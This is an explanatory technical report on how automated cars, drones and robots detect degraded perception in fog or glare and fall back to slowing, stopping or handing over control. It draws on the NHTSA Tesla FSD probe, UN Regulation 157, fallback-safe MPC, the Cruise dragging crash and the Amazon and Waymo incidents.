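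To judge how well a system detects poor visibility, investigators need both the missed detections and the false alarms. NHTSA asked for counts of each, and for details of any changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Raising the detection threshold reduces needless slowdowns, but the system then misses more real fog.

The agency also listed public statements that might lead drivers to expect too much of FSD. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In a partly released 2025 message to Tesla, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted that Tesla tells drivers in its owner's manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. She was concerned that Tesla was promoting FSD to drowsy drivers, who are the least able to supervise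 it.

Some drivers don't supervise their cars. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 cases show that drivers can fall asleep in these cars, but not how often they do or whether FSD was on each time. Even a prompt visibility alert may have no effect on a sleeping driver if it makes no sound.

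### An open investigation and a missing crash rate

NHTSA calls the suspected failure an "alleged defect". Its description of the nine crashes is evidence for that allegation but not a formal finding that the cars have a safety defect. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA closed a different Tesla investigation in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

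Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash. The general detection and alert times were still due in August. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report of a recall, a closure or a finding of defect.

Tesla's full position is hard to assess from public documents. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep parts of its answers to an earlier set of questions permanently confidential, arguing that releasing them would help competitors. Those parts included explanations of how FSD works in reduced visibility. If Tesla makes the same request for its 2026 answers, the intervals may never become public.

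Judging how dangerous FSD is in fog or glare also requires knowing how far it has driven in those conditions. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles over 10 million miles, but 0.09 over 100 million. The distance can't be estimated from the 3.2 million vehicles, because that count includes every car that has ever had FSD active, however little its owner used it.

NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, starting from July 2024. The data will help, but the request doesn't separate clear weather from fog or cover November 2023, when the fatal crash happened. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of similar cars driven manually in the same conditions.

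The count of nine crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office wrote in a 2026 letter that Tesla can be left with no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications. Even if nine were the complete count and the mileage data were perfect, chance would still leave the expected count uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 17.

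The agency does not have to wait for a crash rate, because a monitor that repeatedly fails to warn drivers in common conditions could be defective even if crashes are rare.

### When the system must request a takeover

UN Regulation No. 157 applies to automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation. The driver may stop watching the road, so the system has to drive safely until the driver takes over. The regulation sets out the following sequence:

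1. The system detects that it can't continue. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather, it must issue a "transition demand" as soon as it detects the event.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, and may slow down.
3. If the driver hasn't responded after 4 s at the latest, it must make the demand more insistent.
4. If there is still no response, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 s after the demand began. It may start at once after a severe failure.

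The driver can take over at any point in this sequence. Ten seconds is longer than both of Eriksson and Stanton's median takeover times, but their slowest driver would have needed another 16 s. Under Regulation No. 157, the car would already be slowing down before that driver took over.

Before it needs help, the system also has to check that the driver is available. It looks for at least two kinds of evidence, such as eye movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 s. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver and must issue a transition demand within 15 s of starting the warning. If the driver falls asleep just after the last sign of attention, up to 55 s could pass before the minimum risk manoeuvre begins (30 s before the warning, 15 s of warning and 10 s after the transition demand). This delay is acceptable only if the system can keep driving safely throughout.

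Fog makes that condition hard to meet. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in 10 s, more than twice the 150 m detection range that the regulation requires for that speed. If fog cuts the range to 50 m, a car with the regulation's assumed braking of 5 m/s² and a half-second delay can stop within that range only at 20 m/s (72 km/h) or less. At 20 m/s, it would still cover 200 m during the 10 s wait, four times its detection range.

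Waiting for the driver to take over is therefore safe only if the car first slows to match its visibility and can still detect obstacles at that lower speed. The transition demand gives the driver time, but it doesn't improve the car's perception. If the monitor fails to detect the fog, the sequence never starts. NHTSA is investigating the same weakness in a system that is required to do much less for its driver.

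### The new UN rules on automated driving

The UN regulations adopted in June 2026 cover automated driving systems more broadly, including cars with no driver on board. New UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption. Regulation No. 157, for example, was adopted in June 2020 and took effect in January 2021. On the same timetable, the new rules would take effect in January 2027, so they probably did not yet bind manufacturers in early December 2026. The United States isn't part of the UN agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and would have to write any such requirements into its own law.

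The UN's 2024 guidelines, a preparatory step for these regulations, cover cases where visibility falls outside the operational design domain (ODD). The system should recognise the limits of its ODD, detect when one of its conditions is no longer met, and respond. If it asks a person to take over and the handover fails, it should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. If nobody on board can drive, it has to do this without a handover.

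Under this approach, a manufacturer can exclude dense fog from the ODD, but must then show that the car can recognise it. The approach doesn't set a single minimum visibility for all cars.

### Remote assistance

A driverless car can signal a person elsewhere for help. In remote assistance, that person gives the car information or advice while the car's software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a network connection. The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles allow a remote operator to intervene but not to drive.

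*Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) describes how a Waymo robotaxi in a confusing situation sends a question to an operator, who can view the outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The operator can answer the question or suggest a path, but the car's software decides whether to follow the advice.

An operator can help when the image contains information that the software has misread. For example, a person may recognise a white patch as low sun on a wet road. But if fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, the operator can't see the pedestrian either. The three-dimensional picture doesn't help if it shows only what the software has detected.

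The operator may even see less than the car does, because video compression saves bandwidth partly by discarding faint detail. In the earlier fog example, a dark car 100 m away differed from the fog by only 2 brightness levels. If compression rounds brightness to the nearest multiple of 8, that difference will usually disappear.

A frozen image can mislead an operator too, for example by showing a crossing as empty when people are now on it. Besides the video, operators therefore need the age of each image, the state of each sensor and an estimate of the sensors' current range. Radar returns, images from nearby cars and local weather reports could add independent evidence. Operators also need to be able to answer "I can't tell", and the car needs a safe response when they do.

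Delay limits remote help much as it limits a handover to a driver. A car at 30 m/s travels 252 m before it receives advice if the video takes 0.3 s to arrive, the operator needs 8 s to understand the scene, and the reply takes 0.1 s. Remote assistance therefore suits a car that has stopped or is moving very slowly better than one that has just entered fog on a motorway.

Fog can also affect a whole fleet at once. If 200 cars ask for help together and 20 operators each need a minute per request, the last ones wait ten minutes for an answer. Waymo had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company explains that many of its cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights, and that the surge delayed replies and added to congestion. Unlike in fog, the cars' cameras were working normally, so the operators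 had a clear view of the junctions.

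## Slowing, stopping and other fallbacks without a human

When no driver or remote operator can respond in time, an automated machine needs a fallback it can carry out alone. The table lists six, roughly from mildest to most drastic. All of them depend on some perception.

| Fallback | What the machine must still sense | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | How far ahead is clear, its own speed and what is behind it | As long as it keeps moving |
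| Keep away from hidden areas | Which areas its sensors can't cover | Until it has passed them |
| Move to get a better view | Free space on the way to the new position | Until it gets there |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Whatever that controller uses, such as joint angles | Until normal control returns |
| Retreat | Free space behind it | Until it reaches a safe place |
| Stop | Its own motion and enough clear space to stop in | Until it stops, and longer if it can still be in danger |

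A car in fog has to slow until it can stop within the visible distance, but it also covers distance while slowing. Dropping from 30 to 20 m/s takes 125 m when braking gently at 2 m/s² and 50 m at 5 m/s². Harder braking brings the car to a safe speed sooner but gives the driver behind less time to react.

A car can sometimes drive faster safely if it keeps farther from hidden areas. Suppose a person might walk out from behind a parked van at 1.6 m/s. If the car's path is 2 m from the van, the person reaches it in 1.25 s. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) or less. If the path is 3 m away, the limit rises to about 8 m/s (30 km/h). This doesn't help in dense fog, because the hidden area lies in every direction.

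In fog, a car can get a better view of an object by moving closer. When visibility is 100 m, the object keeps 14% of its contrast at 50 m and 38% at 25 m, but at 25 m the car has half as much room to stop. A robot arm can often move its camera sideways instead, provided it moves only through space it has recently observed.

A simpler controller is useful only if its sensors can detect the hazards ahead. The humanoid in *CAP* could climb stairs with its camera covered but failed every time at a gap. Retreat has a similar weakness, because the space behind a robot may no longer be clear. Three seconds after the robot passes through it, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could be almost 5 m into that space.

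### Planning an escape before it is needed

A machine that plans a fallback only after its camera fails may have none left. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a method that avoids this by keeping a fallback available at every step. The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a planner uses a model of the machine's motion to compute a sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again.

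In this approach, the machine senses its state in two ways. A neural network estimates the full state from camera images and may fail without warning. A "fallback measurement", such as speed from wheel sensors, is assumed to stay accurate. Engineers choose the largest perception error the planner should tolerate. They also choose a recovery set, which is a set of states in which the machine can stay safe using the fallback measurement alone. For a drone, this could be every landed position that isn't on a road.

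The planner repeats these steps:

1. It computes a normal plan for the task and an escape plan that uses only the fallback measurement.
2. It works out every state the machine could reach during the escape, allowing for wind or other disturbances and for the tolerated perception error.
3. It accepts the escape only if all those states satisfy the safety constraint and the last ones lie in the recovery set.
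4. It requires both plans to start with the same action, and the machine carries out that action.
5. If the runtime monitor then raises an alarm, the machine follows the rest of the escape. Otherwise, the planner starts again from the new estimate.

Step 4 keeps the escape available. After the shared action, the machine is already one step into a checked escape, so it can continue that escape without the next image.

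For a car, the escape could be braking in its lane using wheel speeds and a gyroscope. At 20 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 50 m and 4.5 s to stop. If its heading is wrong by one degree at the start, it stops about 0.9 m to one side, roughly the space between a car and the lane marking. The planner would therefore have to slow the car before a bend or a narrow lane, even while the cameras still worked.

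Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine always satisfies its constraints if an escape exists at the start and the perception error stays within the tolerated bound until the alarm. This partly answers Yun and Azizan's objection that a machine can switch to a fallback too late, but the proof still assumes that the alarm comes no later than the first excessive error. Raising the bound triggers the fallback less often but makes the machine more cautious in normal operation.

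They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using recorded perception failures. This limits missed failures, whereas *SAFE* limited false alarms because it used successful episodes. Suppose engineers have recorded the anomaly score at the start of 39 failures and accept a 10% chance of missing the next one. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current score exceeds at least four of the 39 recorded scores. By the ranking argument given earlier, the monitor would miss a new failure of the same kind in four cases out of 40.

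A weak anomaly score doesn't break this guarantee, but it causes more false alarms. If conditions change, the guaranteed chance of staying safe falls by the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. If that distance is 0.2, a 90% guarantee becomes a 70% one.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. The planner first kept an escape to the near side, which slowed the drone, and let it cross once it could escape to the far side. Another planner, which looked for an escape only after the vision failed, brought the drone down on the road. Both planners had a perfect monitor.

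The team tested a realistic monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's network had been trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and the fallback was to brake to a stop when night, rain or snow made the network's estimates unreliable. The team calibrated the system on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With the allowed risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where it braked, it would have left the runway if it had continued. Even with the allowed risk at 5%, the monitor raised almost no alarms in runs without a perception failure.

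Those results apply to weather like that in the calibration runs. A stopped aircraft also counted as safe because the only constraint was to stay on the runway, but on a real runway another aircraft might be landing. A recovery set protects a machine only from the hazards its designers included in the constraint.

### Switching back without rapid alternation

Sinha and colleagues state that their method can't return to normal operation after a fault. This limitation is acceptable for a short taxiing test but not for a car that drives through several patches of fog in an hour.

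A controller that uses the same threshold to stop and resume using a camera can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose a score for image quality hovers around 0.65 and varies randomly by about 0.1 from one image to the next. At 20 images a second, a single threshold of 0.65 would switch the controller about ten times a second. The walking robot in *PROOF* stops using vision when its score falls below 0.5 and resumes only at 0.8. In this example, those thresholds would reduce the switching to about 1.3 times a second, which is still far too often. Averaging ten images at a time as well would reduce it to about once in five days, but would add up to half a second of delay. Real errors persist from image to image, so the true improvement would be smaller.

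Alternation can also happen without noise, because a fallback can remove the problem that triggered it. In the earlier wrist-camera example, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s had 20 pixels of motion blur. Suppose its software halves the speed whenever blur exceeds 15 pixels. The blur drops to 10 pixels, the software restores full speed, and the blur returns to 20.

A second threshold of 7 pixels breaks this loop. The arm stays slow until better light allows the exposure to drop from 20 ms to 14 ms, which reduces the blur to 7 pixels. At full speed the blur will then be 14 pixels, still under the limit. The lower threshold must be less than half the upper one here because the fallback halves the blur.

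A machine should also have a new escape plan before it resumes, because its old one started from a different place. Each time it resumes, the monitor might miss the next fault. If the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each fault, independently of the others, it has a 41% chance of missing at least one in five.

### Where a stop creates a new hazard

A minimal risk condition is only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Despite the name, its risk may not be the lowest possible.

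In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked the ways its cars would stop after a serious malfunction. A car that could still drive would pull over at the side of the road. A car that had lost part of its main driving functions would slow gradually while steering out of places such as junctions. A car that had lost all of them would stop quickly in its lane, leaving it the most exposed of the three.

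The risk of stopping in a lane depends on the traffic behind. Suppose visibility is 50 m and a human driver approaches a stopped car at 30 m/s. Most drivers respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead within about 1.5 s, according to the investigation in Cruise's filing. The driver covers 45 m in that time, brakes at 6 m/s² over the last 5 m and hits the car at about 104 km/h. If the car ahead had kept moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the same driver would have slowed to its speed with almost 9 m to spare.

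A flying drone can't stop by switching off. It can hover, but it must measure its position to stay in place. Without that measurement, the simulated drone in Sinha and colleagues' tests could drift in the wind at about 0.33 m/s, or 20 m in a minute. Landing ends the drift but requires clear ground.

A walking robot can't freeze in mid-step either. In the simplest model of balance, a robot whose centre of mass is at height z and moves forward at speed v can come to rest only if it puts its foot about v·√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where g is gravitational acceleration. For a height of 0.9 m and a speed of 1 m/s, this distance is 0.30 m. If the foot on the ground reaches only 0.15 m ahead, the robot has to take another step before it can stand still. Its fallback therefore needs enough perception, or enough sense of touch, to place that step.

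The right way to stop a robot arm depends on what the arm is touching. Cutting all power may make a suction gripper drop a heavy load. Locking the joints keeps the load in place, but if the arm is pressing someone's hand against a table, locking them keeps the hand trapped. In that case, the arm should reduce its force or back away. The arm can block a camera's view of the contact, so force sensors and the record of whether the gripper has closed are more useful for telling which case applies.

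### The Cruise robotaxi that moved after stopping

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. The timeline below comes from Koopman and from the engineering firm Exponent's investigation for Cruise.

| Time after impact | Event |
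|---|---|
| −0.3 s | The car correctly identifies the pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Its left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
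| 8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

Exponent found that the car's own body had largely hidden the pedestrian from its lidar just before the impact. Only her raised leg was in view, towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

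The car was already in the outermost lane, where that response would have let it stay. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position. If either the impact location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

The missing information was available from one side camera, which showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't identify them. The car eventually stopped in response to its wheel sensor readings, although the software didn't interpret them as a sign of a trapped person. Koopman writes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

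Exponent identified no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so this was a hazard of the kind ISO 21448 covers. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. That rule would have required much less perception than judging where the impact occurred. It would also leave some cars standing in traffic after harmless bumps, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the software has just lost track of a pedestrian.

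### Amazon's drones and the meaning of "landed"

Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Oregon on 16 December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the drones shut off their propellers four minutes apart, at 66 m and 56 m above the ground. Ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from 66 m would hit the ground at about 130 km/h.

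The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that in one of the crashes, a recent software update had caused a wrong altitude indication, which led to the loss of engine power (finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). Claims Journal, citing NTSB documents, reports that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain, and that faulty lidar readings then made the software register a landing.

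The role of rain is disputed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The crashes are therefore poor evidence about lidar in rain, though they are still good evidence of what a false altitude can do.

Switching off the propellers is a safe final state only on the ground. In flight it makes the drone fall, so the software needs strong evidence of a landing before doing it. Claims Journal reports that the previous model had two switches that closed on contact with the ground, and required two of its three sensors to agree that it had landed, so one false lidar reading wouldn't have been enough to shut off the propellers. Amazon called the report misleading, said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and described the newer drone as safer than its predecessors.

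A later test showed that a planned emergency landing can fail in good visibility. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how Amazon placed a cart in an MK30's delivery area in February 2025 and flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart on the way down. After reaching the ground, it rose again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed.

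Visibility was 10 miles, and Amazon reported no earlier malfunction. According to FLYING, the MK30 uses onboard perception to look for a clear spot when it makes an emergency landing. This fallback therefore can't be an independent backup if that perception has failed.

### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that during the power cut of 20 December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of a junction when the company's remote operators were slow to answer requests about dark traffic lights. Other cars had to swerve around them.

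Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. It doesn't say how many cars got stuck, so the failure rate is unknown.

Stopping can be reasonable for one car but dangerous when a whole fleet does it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency services after an earthquake or fire. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, which remote help depends on. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking each other, so operators may have to move particular cars first.

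Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The cars could pull over because their sensors still worked. In dense fog, every car would have to use degraded sensors to find a free space at the roadside to follow the same instruction.

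### Comparing continued slow driving with a stop

Whether a car should stop depends on the chance and severity of each possible crash. Suppose dense fog covers a motorway with no hard shoulder. The car can creep to the next exit in about two minutes, or stop in its lane and wait ten minutes for help. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and harm is measured on a scale where a fatal crash is 100.

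| Choice | Car hits something it failed to detect | Another vehicle hits the car | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | 1% × 20 = 0.2 | 0.5% × 40 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Stop in the lane | 0 | 2% × 80 = 1.6 | 1.6 |

With these numbers, continuing is four times better than stopping. Stopping becomes better if the chance of hitting something undetected rises above 7%, because 7% × 20 + 0.2 = 1.6, which equals the figure for stopping. It also becomes better if the chance of another vehicle hitting the stopped car falls below 0.5%, as it might on a closed road or in a lay-by.

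Whether to stop also depends on how long the car must wait for help. If the 2% risk builds up evenly over ten minutes, stopping is better when help will arrive within two and a half minutes. A queue of requests from other cars can therefore make stopping the worse choice by delaying help.

The probability of hitting something undetected is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what the sensors are missing. If the software estimates 1% and the true figure is 10%, continuing has an expected harm of 2.2 and stopping would have been better. A car without a reliable estimate of its own visibility can't compare continuing with stopping in this way.

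For the Cruise car, the comparison favours staying still. Suppose waiting in a city lane carries a 0.5% chance of a collision with a harm of 20, which is an expected harm of 0.1, and dragging a person has a harm of 80. Moving the car is then worse if the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 1 in 800. Cruise's collision software treated anything the car hit as a possible pedestrian unless it was a vehicle or other large object, so there was no basis for assuming a chance that low after this impact.
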